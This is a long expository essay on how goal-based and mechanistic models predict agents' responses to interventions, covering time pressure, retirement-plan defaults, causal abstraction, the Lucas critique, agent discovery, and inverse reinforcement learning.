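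Chen and Krajbich tested the effect of time pressure on 102 people, who each made 200 choices about dividing money with an anonymous partner. In one choice, a person could take 95 and leave the partner 18, or take 85 and leave 21. Participants had two seconds for each of 50 choices, had to look at the options for ten seconds before each of another 50, and made the remaining 100 in their own time. Under time pressure, the selfish participants became more selfish and the generous ones more generous. If the evidence had started halfway between the two options, time pressure should have pushed everyone toward choosing each option half the time.

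A biased starting point can produce this pattern. If the evidence starts near the option that a person usually chooses, bringing the thresholds closer leaves less time for new evidence to pull it away. Chen and Krajbich estimated each person's starting point from the unhurried choices alone. People whose starting points were nearer the generous option tended to be more generous under pressure than after a delay (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.46). The starting points estimated from unhurried choices therefore helped to predict how time pressure would affect people's choices. For further unhurried choices, the process model had no consistent advantage over a plain statistical model of the payoffs, which had slightly smaller errors for the selfishly inclined group and larger ones for the generous group.

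On average, time pressure may do very little. In the first study of *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, it reduced generous choices from 41.1 to 36.5 percent, but two replications did not find the drop. We would expect this if time pressure makes some people more generous and others less generous. Researchers also disagree about whether time pressure changes only the thresholds. *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* lists studies in which instructions to be quick also affected the drift rate or the time spent on things other than deciding.

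For the commuter, a habit could mean that the decision process starts close to choosing the bridge. Being in a hurry would then make the commuter more likely to take the bridge, even on a slow morning when replanning favors the tunnel.

### Changing the process instead of the payoffs

Mechanistic models can represent interventions that don't change a person's aims, information or payoffs, such as time pressure and fatigue. Removing a cue is another. If roadworks send the commuter around her usual junction, the sight of it no longer triggers the turn. Rewording a choice, say by listing the bridge as "your usual route", may shift the starting point. Changing a default alters what happens if she never decides, as when a navigation app loads the tunnel route unless she picks another. A goal-based model has no variable for any of these, though its defenders can treat a label as information or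 a settings menu as effort, and sometimes that will be enough.

A change of default at a large American company shows how big such an effect can be. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied the company's 401(k) plan, a retirement account to which employees contribute part of their pay. Until April 1998, employees who wanted to join had to fill out a form or make a phone call. The company then began enrolling new hires automatically, at 3 percent of pay, unless they declined. The employer's matching contributions and the choice of investments stayed the same.

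Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after, once each group had been at the firm for 3 to 15 months. Participation in the plan was 37 percent in the earlier group and 86 percent in the later group. This was not a randomized experiment, and the firm had dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time. To check whether the waiting period mattered, the researchers compared two groups who both had to sign up, only one of which had waited a full year to become eligible. Their participation at 15 to 27 months was 48.7 and 49.4 percent, so the waiting period seems to have mattered little.

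The default also affected how much people saved. Of all the automatically enrolled hires, 65.1 percent were contributing exactly 3 percent of pay, compared with 4.4 percent of the earlier group. This increase is larger than the increase in participation, so some people who would have joined anyway and picked another rate apparently stayed at the default.

A goal-based model could count the effort of filling out a form as a reason not to join, but by 15 months employees who joined could receive a match worth up to 3 percent of their pay, and about half of those who had to sign up still hadn't. Some may have needed the cash. Madrian and Shea attribute the default's effect partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as the company's advice. A goal-based model can treat the advice as a change in beliefs, but inertia is harder to explain this way, particularly as many of these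 people seem to have wanted to save. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm that had required new employees to choose whether to join. At three months, participation was 28 percentage points higher under that requirement than after the firm switched to ordinary sign-up, under which employees took two and a half years to reach the same level.

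The default effect changes over time, as the stored-value learner's behavior does, but for a different reason. Beshears and colleagues report that automatic enrollment at several large employers raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months but by only 31 to 34 points after three years, because employees who had to sign up gradually did so. The effect on savings shrinks even more. Extrapolating from the first year suggests a gain equal to 2.2 percent of pay, but the researchers put it at 0.6 percent after accounting for this catching up, for matching money that people forfeit when they leave early and for withdrawals when they change jobs. A model that represented only the moment of enrollment would therefore predict initial participation correctly but greatly overestimate the effect on savings.

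### Would a complete mechanism answer everything?

A modeler who had every equation governing the commuter's behavior, along with the distribution of the noise, would have a full structural causal model of her and could answer any interventional or counterfactual question about her. If she plans, the equations include her planner, so the model can predict as easily as a goal-based model that she will find the ferry. If she plans only on some mornings, the equations determine which ones. On this argument, a complete and correct mechanism can answer every question that a goal-based model can, as well as questions about hurry, cues and defaults. A cloned policy, a stored-value learner and a drift-diffusion model are only fragments of such a mechanism, so their failures don't show that the complete mechanism would fail.

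The Martians who predict from physics alone are the extreme case of this idea. Dennett takes them from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who supposed that they could predict, days ahead, the ink marks on the tape that records the Dow Jones average. Nozick was asking whether people would then have beliefs only in the eyes of less intelligent observers. But if the Martians can do this, they also seem able to predict what people will do without attributing goals to them.

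Dennett replies, as he does in the example of the bottle of wine, that the Martians would miss a pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers on the phone, but they would not see that countless other motions, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

This reply shows that the Martians' physics lacks the terms of most questions about people, though it doesn't identify any physical event they get wrong. If the question is whether the broker would still have bought the shares had his phone been dead, a Martian can calculate where every particle would have gone, but then has to sort the results into purchases and everything else, and particle physics has no category of purchases. The Martian might work one out by running many variations and noting which differences leave the market unchanged, but that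 would amount to rediscovering the goal-based pattern. So the argument for a complete mechanism holds only if the modeler can also translate the mechanism's states into the terms of the question, which is easy for bridges and tunnels.

A more practical objection is that predicting from a mechanism can take too much calculation. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with three turns on or stays on, and all others turn off. That rule is the complete mechanism, with no noise and nothing hidden. Yet one can build a working computer out of such cells, and the computer can play chess. It might need about 10 trillion cells. To predict its next move from the rule, one would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks,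 while somebody who recognizes the chess program can predict the move by looking for a good one.

The shortcut can fail if the program plays badly or if stray cells drift in and break the machine. Once the machine is broken, we can predict what happens next only from the rule for the cells. Dennett grants that predictions about people can fail in the same way, since nobody is perfectly rational or immune to forgetting and fatigue. He compares describing some breakdowns in terms of beliefs to drawing the wiring diagram of an amplifier that has partly melted. He therefore concedes that we can use a mechanism to answer questions we can't answer from aims.

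Which model to use then depends on how much errors matter and how much work each prediction takes. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the same noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown sees a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise and makes fewer errors, but has to work much harder for each prediction. Jones may still get richer by making more bets. A city that wants to know how many of 50,000 drivers will switch away from a slow bridge might reasonably use a simple pattern, as Jones does. An employer who wants to know how many people will keep a default option probably shouldn't, because what a simple pattern treats as noise accounts for most of the answer in that case.

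Nobody has a complete mechanistic model of a person, and Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm one. Evidence for a mechanism at one level raises new questions about how its parts work, and when a model fails a test, it's unclear which of its many assumptions is wrong. Even a process model that fits the data well can point to the wrong process. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 22 people had three quarters of a second to choose between two bundles of prizes. The original researchers had fitted a drift-diffusion model and concluded that people lowered their decision thresholds for hard choices. Ritz and colleagues reproduced this result with the same model, then showed that thresholds that fall as time passes, or a different way of accumulating evidence, could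 explain the behavior without people adjusting their thresholds to the difficulty of the choice.

A more detailed model can make the problem worse when data are scarce. The full drift-diffusion model has seven parameters, and the simplified version has three. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove describe simulations in which the simplified version recovered real differences between individuals while the full one failed to recover some of them. Even the simplified version needs response times. The data from the commuter's 100 mornings determine only the product $av$, so a forecaster would have to time her at the junction to predict how hurry and fatigue would each affect her decisions.

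## Which interventions each kind of model can answer

Every usable model of the commuter leaves something out, and whether the omission matters depends on which changes the model is used to predict. A model without fatigue may predict her response to a toll well enough, but it can't predict the effect of a bad night's sleep. Research on causal abstraction, the relation between a detailed causal model and a coarser one of the same system, provides a criterion for when the coarser model is adequate.

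### Intervening and summarizing

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, require the two models to agree about the effects of interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe this as taking two routes to the same place. A modeler can intervene in the detailed model and then summarize what happens, or summarize the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model. The coarse model is adequate for a set of interventions $\mathcal{I}$ if both routes always give the same probabilities:

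$$\tau\big(P_L^{do(i)}\big) = P_H^{do(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } \mathcal{I}.$$

Here $P_L^{do(i)}$ is the distribution of outcomes in the detailed model after intervention $i$, and $P_H$ is the corresponding distribution in the coarse model. The function $\tau$ turns each detailed state into a coarse one, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions.

Suppose the bridge is slow, and the commuter takes the tunnel only if she has heard about the delay and has time to think. If she hasn't heard or is in a hurry, she takes the bridge out of habit. A coarse, goal-based model leaves out whether she is in a hurry and predicts that she takes the tunnel whenever she has heard about the delay.

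| Intervention | State in the detailed model | Summary of that state | State in the coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her, leave her time | heard, unhurried, tunnel | heard, tunnel | heard, tunnel |
| Keep it from her, leave her time | not heard, unhurried, bridge | not heard, bridge | not heard, bridge |
| Keep it from her, make her late | not heard, hurried, bridge | not heard, bridge | not heard, bridge |
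| Tell her, make her late | heard, hurried, bridge | heard, bridge | heard, tunnel |

The last two columns differ only in the bottom row. The coarse model is therefore good enough for a radio station deciding what to broadcast to unhurried drivers, but it fails for an employer who might also make her late. If she is late on a fifth of mornings for reasons of her own, a modeler can treat that as noise and predict that she will take the tunnel with probability 0.8 when she has heard. That prediction will be right until something changes how often she is late.

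In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters in three groups of 33 respond to two campaign advertisements. A coarse model that keeps only the group totals and the winner can predict what would happen if the campaign ran either advertisement or both. It can't represent changing only the third voter's vote, because it has no variables for individual voters.

A coarse model can also fail by lumping together states that have different effects. Some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so the effect depends on which of them the diet raised. A goal-based model that treats all news of a delay alike could make a similar mistake if a flashing sign at the junction interrupted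 the commuter's habit but a radio report at breakfast did not.

Beckers and Halpern ask whether a model made of beliefs and desires could be a faithful abstraction of one made of neurons. They think the 2017 definition is too easy to satisfy, partly because a modeler can choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$ and so hide important differences between interventions. In their stricter definitions, $\tau$ determines which interventions correspond. The strictest also requires each coarse variable to summarize a separate group of detailed variables, so wanting a short drive and believing that the bridge is slow would each need their own neurons. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that meet a slightly weaker standard without such a division. A goal-based model could therefore predict the effects of interventions correctly even if no part of the brain corresponded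 to a particular aim.

### Why fitted coefficients move

Economists had reached a similar idea decades earlier. In 1953 Jacob Marschak considered a firm that pays a tax on what it produces. While the tax rate stays the same, the firm can decide how much to produce from past records of output and profit, but if the rate changes, it needs to know about demand and costs. Leonid Hurwicz argued in 1962 that whether an equation counts as structural depends on which changes one considers. Similarly, whether a coarse model is adequate depends on the set $\mathcal{I}$.

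In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) criticized the large forecasting models of the time and credited Marschak with anticipating the criticism. The models were equations fitted to past data on variables such as consumption, investment and prices. To compare government programs, economists changed the program variables and kept the fitted coefficients. Lucas objected that the coefficients reflect decisions people made under the old program, and that people with the same aims will decide differently under a new one.

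One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 percent of its value each year, and the firm could earn 14 percent on its money elsewhere. If we ignore taxes on profits, using the machine for a year costs the firm $29.

Now the government offers a 10 percent credit, so the machine costs $90. If the credit is permanent, new machines will also cost $90 next year, so what is left of this one will be worth 85 percent of $90, and the cost of a year's use falls to $26.10. If the credit ends after a year, new machines will cost $100 again, so what is left will be worth 85 percent of $100, and the cost of a year's use falls to $17.60. Like a sale, a temporary credit gives firms a reason to buy now.

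Suppose the government follows a simple rule. After a year without the credit, it introduces one with probability $q$, and after a year with the credit, it keeps it with probability $p$. Let $\Psi$ be the size of the credit as a fraction of the price, $r$ the return elsewhere and $\delta$ the yearly loss of value. When the credit comes on, the cost of a year's use falls, per dollar of the machine's price, by

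$$\Psi\,\big[\,1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta)\,\big].$$

In Lucas's model, firms' demand for machines responds to this cost in a fixed way, so the coefficient that an economist would fit to data on credits and investment is proportional to the expression in brackets. That expression includes $p$ and $q$, which belong to the government's rule. If credits come very rarely and then stay, it equals 0.29. If they last one year and are then absent for five years on average, it equals 1.31. An economist who fitted the coefficient under the first rule and used it under the second would predict an effect 4.5 times too small, although the firms' aims and technology had not changed. (Lucas expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller in reality, because firms take time to adjust.)

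The fitted equation might forecast investment very well while the old rule lasted, so Lucas gave good forecasts no weight as evidence about new rules. In terms of causal abstraction, the equation is adequate for switching the credit on and off under the existing rule, but not for changing the rule. With a goal-based model, the modeler can put in the new $p$ and $q$ and solve the firm's problem again.

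Lucas claimed this advantage only for rules that people understand. When a government improvises, people learn the new pattern gradually and unsystematically, and he saw no way to forecast what they would do. He concluded that policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

### Testing the Lucas critique

Lucas showed that fitted coefficients can change. How much they change depends on how much the rule changes and how much people's choices depend on their expectations. A goal-based model can also be unstable if the modeler is wrong about people's aims or how they form expectations.

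Estrella and Fuhrer tested both kinds of model on American data from 1966 to 1997 in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (1999), which became *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003). In October 1979, the Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates, so coefficients that depend on its rule should have changed then. The backward-looking model predicted inflation and output from their own past values and past interest rates. The forward-looking models were goal-based, with equations derived from the choices of households and firms that pursue their aims and forecast the future as well as possible.

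The backward-looking model showed no clear change after 1979. If its coefficients had stayed the same, a difference as large as the observed one would have occurred by chance 35 percent of the time. The corresponding probability was less than one in a trillion for the basic forward-looking model and 0.15 percent for a version with persistent shocks.

These results are weaker evidence against goal-based models than they seem. The basic forward-looking model failed only because its intercepts, which reflect the average levels of inflation and output, shifted. It also fitted so badly that a change in its other coefficients would have been hard to detect. From 1966 to 1979, the correlation between its predictions of inflation and actual inflation was −0.75, compared with 0.80 for the backward-looking model. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the date of a break instead of fixing it in advance,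 they also found one in the backward-looking model (p = 0.019). Their results still show that deriving a model from people's aims doesn't guarantee that its parameters will stay constant.

Backward-looking models could also look stable even if Lucas is right. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had. He fitted a backward-looking model to 120 quarters from before each change and 120 from after it, then tested whether the coefficients differed, repeating this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules. The test would find a break about 5 percent of the time even if the coefficients had not changed. Across the combinations, it found one in a median of 6 percent of the simulated histories and a maximum of 16 percent.

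The coefficients did move in these economies, but usually only a little. In a simple version of the model where people look ahead only moderately, a much more aggressive interest-rate rule lowers the coefficient linking this period's output to the last from 0.92 to 0.88. When people look ahead to an extreme degree, the same change lowers it from 0.65 to 0.37. When output responded roughly twice as strongly to interest rates, the test found a break in up to 45 percent of histories. Rudebusch therefore warns against using a backward-looking model for rules outside historical experience, even if it has remained stable through past changes.

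Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, reply that these tests were too weak. The standard test assumes that the random errors in the equations are equally large before and after the change. But a change in the central bank's rule can itself make the errors smaller, which hides the movement in the coefficients. In their simulations, the standard test detected a break in the inflation equation 9 percent of the time, and a corrected test 45 percent. For output, the figures were 3 and 17 percent. When they applied a corrected test to American data from 1960 to 2005, they found breaks in the equations for output, inflation and interest rates, all between 1980 and 1983.

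Their main simulation makes a drastic change, from a rule so weak that the economy has many possible equilibria to one that leaves only one. With a milder change, the correction raises the detection rate for inflation only from 10 to 23 percent. Still, the breaks found in the real data make it hard to treat the earlier results as evidence that fitted coefficients are safe. Forward-looking models aren't safe either, since Hurtado's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* found drift in most parameters of a modern one.

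This research compares only a few models of a national economy across a few rule changes, and, as with the warning sign, a stable average can hide individual changes in opposite directions. Economists can test predictions of individual choices more directly by withholding the data on a new program and predicting its effects. Still, the macroeconomic results suggest that a modeler choosing between the two kinds of model should consider how large the change is compared with past ones and whether people will know about it.

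### Changes before and after the choice

Lucas's distinction between rules that people understand and rules that they don't has a precise counterpart in causal models of agents. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. Cheese is in the right square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left.

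If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it goes left, so it should go right. Now an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, which puts the cheese in the left square most of the time. A mouse that knows this goes left and still succeeds with probability 0.70. A mouse that doesn't know goes right as before, and its chance falls to 0.30.

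An ordinary causal model has variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. A mechanized causal model adds a variable for the rule behind each of them. The rule for position is the chance of slipping, the rule for the cheese is the chance of each location, and the rule for the choice is the mouse's policy. ("Mechanism" here means any such rule, including a plan, so a mechanized model isn't the same as a mechanistic one.) Arrows run from the first two rules to the policy, because a mouse that knew about a change in either would choose differently. The usual structural causal model leaves out such arrows and assumes that an intervention on one equation doesn't change the others.

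The effect of a change depends on whether agents can take it into account when they choose their policies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond et al., 2023) calls a change that they can take into account a pre-policy intervention, and one that comes too late a post-policy intervention. For a pre-policy intervention, the modeler changes the game and then works out what the agents will do. For a post-policy intervention, the modeler works out the policies for the original game and keeps them fixed when making the change. In an experiment with many trials, moving the cheese permanently and letting the mouse learn is a pre-policy intervention, while moving it once, after the mouse has settled into a routine, is a post-policy one.

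Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone fails this test because it would keep switching on the heater in the cold even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. A trained AI system with a fixed policy usually also fails, while the training process that produced it passes.

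On a given morning, a commuter's habit of driving may be as fixed as the thermostat's wiring, but over several months the learning that formed the habit can change it. As in the stored-value example, a goal-based model may predict what she will eventually do after a change but not what she will do on the first morning.

The same framework also helps identify what an agent wants for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, a mouse that cared only about cheese would stop responding to changes in the ice. Likewise, if the commuter's employer stopped caring when she arrived and she still avoided slow routes, she presumably minds the driving itself. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly if, among other things, agents respond optimally to every change. People who sometimes act from habit break that assumption,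 so if they didn't respond to a change, that would not show that they don't care about it.

### A closure with and without warning

Suppose the city closes the bridge for a day. A driver who turns toward it reaches a barrier after five minutes and has to go back to the junction and take the tunnel, so the trip takes 35 minutes instead of 25.

If the city announces the closure the evening before and the commuter hears about it, the change comes before she chooses her policy. With her sensitivity of 0.44 per minute, the goal-based model gives a probability of 1/82, or about 0.01, that she turns toward the bridge. Without an announcement, she chooses using the old travel times, and the probability is 0.90. Her average trip takes about 25 minutes with the announcement and 34 without it. A model of pure habit gives 0.90 in both cases. A city could therefore compare the models by announcing only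 some closures and counting the cars that reach the barrier in each case.

The timing of an intervention is relative to a particular decision. A surprise bridge closure comes after the commuter's choice at the junction but before her choice at the barrier, where even a habitual driver has to do something else. If the bridge is still closed the next morning, the closure comes before every choice she makes that morning. The goal-based model then predicts that she goes straight to the tunnel, while a habit model can predict that she turns toward the bridge again.

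An announcement also reaches some drivers and not others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework so that each agent responds only to the interventions visible to it. If 60 percent of drivers like the commuter heard the announcement, the goal-based model would predict that 37 percent of all such drivers turn toward the bridge. That calculation assumes that traffic flows freely in the tunnel. If everyone who hears switches, the tunnel may jam, and each driver's best route depends on what the others do. The modeler then has to look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no driver would gain by being the only one to change route. There may be several equilibria, so even knowing every driver's aims and information might not be enough to determine the forecast.

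### Six kinds of change

The mechanistic predictions in the table below come from the models of stored values, habits and single decisions, none of which includes a planner. The rows on information, cues, internal processes and aims use the 30-minute bridge as their background.

| What changes | Goal-based prediction | Assumption it needs | Mechanistic prediction | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
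| Payoffs: a toll on the bridge | She switches as soon as she knows, if the toll outweighs the time saved | The modeler knows how she trades money against time | She keeps taking the bridge at first, then shifts as she pays the toll | Tolls affect her stored values at a rate the modeler knows |
| Dynamics: the bridge slows to 30 minutes | The probability of the bridge falls from 0.90 to 0.10 once she knows | Her aims stay the same and she replans | It falls gradually with each slow trip | Her learning rate stays the same |
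| Information: a radio report of the delay | She takes the tunnel with probability 0.90 | She hears the report, believes it and replans | Nothing changes until she has crossed the slow bridge | Only her own trips change her stored values |
| Cues: roadworks take her around the usual junction | No change if the travel times stay the same | The junction gives her no information and has no value to her | The habitual turn becomes less likely | The junction is what triggers the turn |
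| Internal processes: hurry or fatigue | No change, unless the modeler adjusts her sensitivity | Hurry and fatigue don't affect how she plans | Her route probabilities and decision times change | The modeler knows which part of the process each one affects |
| Aims: flexible hours halve the cost of a minute | The probability of the bridge rises from 0.10 to 0.25 | The modeler learns her new aims from another source | Her habit stays the same at first | The change in her aims doesn't disrupt the habit |

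## What observed behavior leaves undecided about new situations

The forecast probability that the commuter will take a 30-minute bridge is 0.10 if she dislikes spending time on the road, but 0.90 if she only likes crossing the bridge. Her choices on the 100 mornings fit both aims equally well, so a goal-based model gives no definite prediction until the modeler decides which aim she has.

She could also have both motives. Let $w$ be the cost of a minute to her and $b$ the value she places on taking the bridge, in units that make her sensitivity equal to 1. On an ordinary morning the bridge saves five minutes, so the log-odds that she takes it (the natural logarithm of the odds) are $5w + b$. Her record fixes this sum at $\ln 9$, about 2.2, but says nothing about how it divides between the two terms. When the bridge takes 30 minutes, it costs her five minutes, and

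$$P(\text{bridge}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5w - b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{10w}/9}.$$

If she might enjoy driving or dislike the bridge, any probability between 0 and 1 is possible. If the modeler rules out both, any probability from 0.10 to 0.90 is still possible.

### Rewards that fit the same record

Researchers call all the reward functions that would produce the observed behavior the feasible set. What belongs to it depends on how they think rewards lead to behavior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, define it for several common assumptions. For a person who always takes a best action, it is

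$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : \pi(s) \in \arg\max_a Q^*_r(s,a) \text{ for every state } s \text{ that she visits} \,\},$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the action she takes in state $s$ and $Q^*_r$ gives the value of each action under reward $r$. For softmax choice, the values must reproduce the observed probabilities instead.

More data of the same kind will not reduce this set to one function. Suppose we change the commuter's reward function by adding 10 points for turning left at the junction and subtracting 10 as she leaves the bridge. As long as left leads to the bridge, the points cancel, and she behaves as she would without them. If the city rearranges the lanes so that left leads to the tunnel, she keeps the 10 points, and the original and changed reward functions predict different turns.

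A modeler with no further data could pick one reward function from the set, guard against the worst of them or average over them all. Averaging sounds the most neutral, but it requires weights. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 seems fair, yet Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can favor some policies over others before anyone has observed anything. They choose the range of rewards so that every policy they consider gets the same weight. They then show that the action that does best on average is the one that does best under the average reward, which has a simple formula. For a person who always takes a best action, the average reward is 1 for the actions she took and 0 for the alternatives, in the states she visited. For one common version of softmax choice, it is

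$$\bar r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

The commuter therefore gets a reward of $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$ for turning toward the bridge and $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ for turning toward the tunnel. Once on the bridge she has only one possible action, which has probability 1 and so a reward of $\ln 1 = 0$. Ten extra minutes there do not lower her reward, and a softmax planner with sensitivity 1 still takes the bridge with probability 0.90. Averaging over her possible aims here gives the same forecast as a model of pure habit.

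The same thing happened in Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, where a new grid world reversed the effect of every arrow key and the method repeated the original moves as far as possible. They designed the method to choose actions for a machine, so they don't offer the average as a forecast of anyone's behavior. But the average does show that the forecast of 0.10 came from the modeler's existing belief that people dislike delays. The 100 mornings contain no evidence for that belief.

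### Observing a second environment

Some of the missing evidence can come from watching the same person under different conditions. Suppose snow adds ten minutes to both routes. The bridge still saves five minutes, the log-odds are still $5w + b$, and the modeler learns nothing new. Now suppose that minor repairs slow the bridge to 25 minutes, the same as the tunnel. The log-odds are then just $b$. She takes the bridge half the time if she cares only about minutes, and nine times in ten if she only likes the bridge. With both records, the modeler can work out $w$ and $b$ and forecast her response to a 30-minute bridge, although she has never faced one. (This assumes that ten extra minutes bother her exactly twice as much as five.)

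Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general condition. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Under given dynamics $P$, some changes to the weights would leave behavior exactly as it is, so no amount of observation can detect them. The remaining directions, which observation can detect, form the identifiable subspace $U_P$. A reward learned under dynamics $P_1, \dots, P_k$ transfers to new dynamics $P$ if

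$$U_P \subseteq U_{P_1} + \dots + U_{P_k}.$$

Together, the old environments must reveal everything about the reward that affects behavior in the new one. Earlier work that Villin and colleagues cite shows that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the whole reward, except for a constant that doesn't affect behavior. The 25-minute bridge meets this condition, but snow on both routes does not.

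These results assume that the person has the same aims in every environment and always plans the way the model assumes. The modeler must also know how actions change each environment and how random the person's choices are. A commuter who drives out of habit would take the 25-minute bridge on 90 percent of mornings too, and the modeler would wrongly conclude that she likes it.

A second environment that can distinguish the two motives in principle may still provide little evidence. Slowing the tunnel to 30 minutes gives log-odds of $10w + b$, which also separates the motives. But a commuter who cares only about time would then use the tunnel about once in 100 mornings, so one trip more or less would greatly change the estimate. After 100 mornings in each environment, a rough 95 percent interval for her probability of taking the 30-minute bridge would run from nearly 0 to 0.87. If the second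 environment were the 25-minute bridge instead, the interval would run from 0.04 to 0.24.

Villin and colleagues study how to choose such environments. Their method starts with a rough estimate of the reward from observing the expert in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal the most about what is still poorly known. They tested it on randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions, using ten training environments and 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert. The table shows how much reward each approach lost, multiplied by 100, in the worst of 1,000 new environments.

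| What was learned, and where | Training environments equally different from one another | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen for information from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments taken in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy trained to be robust across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

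A reward learned in a single environment did worse than a cloned policy in both columns. The usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore holds only if the modeler has seen the person act under varied enough dynamics. The experiment also favors reward learning, because its simulated expert replanned perfectly in every environment, which real people may not do.

In a second test, with 100 random mazes, choosing environments for information did as well with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked off every goal. These mazes are informative because an agent that wanders at random in one shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

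Choosing environments well can only help so much. Villin and colleagues bound the loss in a new environment by two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second depends on directions that no available environment reveals, so more demonstrations don't reduce it. For example, if all the available roads are toll-free, varying their travel times won't show how the commuter feels about paying eight dollars.

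### Known aims and unknown beliefs

A modeler who knew exactly what an agent wanted could still fail to predict its choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that acts on an internal causal model of the world. An observer can see the system's decisions and their results but not the model.

In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and the AI tries to make $Y$ as high as possible on average. Blood pressure, $Z$, which is either 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. The AI has learned the effects of both treatments correctly. Now some patients start taking a second drug that fixes $Z$ at 1. Which treatment will the AI prefer for them?

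Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that match all the data. Each model has five equally common types of patient, whom nobody can tell apart in advance. The table gives the outcomes under treatments 0 and 1, in that order.

| Patient type | Usual $Z$ | Outcomes at usual $Z$, both models | Outcomes with $Z$ fixed at 1, first model | Outcomes with $Z$ fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
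| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

For patients on the second drug, an AI with the first model chooses treatment 1 and an AI with the second chooses treatment 0. The models are the same for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They differ for the other three types, whose outcomes at that level nobody has seen.

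The same reasoning leads to a general test, their Theorem 1. It concerns an intervention that sets $Z$ to $z$, in a context $c$ (whatever the agent can see before it decides). From the cases in which the agent took decision $d$, the observer calculates three numbers: the share $p_d$ in which $Z$ was $z$, the share $q_d$ in which $Z$ was $z$ and the context was $c$, and the average utility $u_d$ in the cases that $q_d$ counts. The observer can rule out decision $d'$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

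$$\frac{q_d\,u_d}{q_d + (1 - p_d)} > \frac{q_{d'}\,u_{d'} + (1 - p_{d'})}{q_{d'} + (1 - p_{d'})}.$$

The left side is the lowest average utility that $d$ could have after the intervention, given the data, and the right side is the highest that $d'$ could have. In cases where $Z$ would have been $z$ anyway, the intervention changes nothing, so the data give the utility. In the remaining cases, a share of $1 - p_d$ for $d$ and $1 - p_{d'}$ for $d'$, the utility could be anything from 0 to 1.

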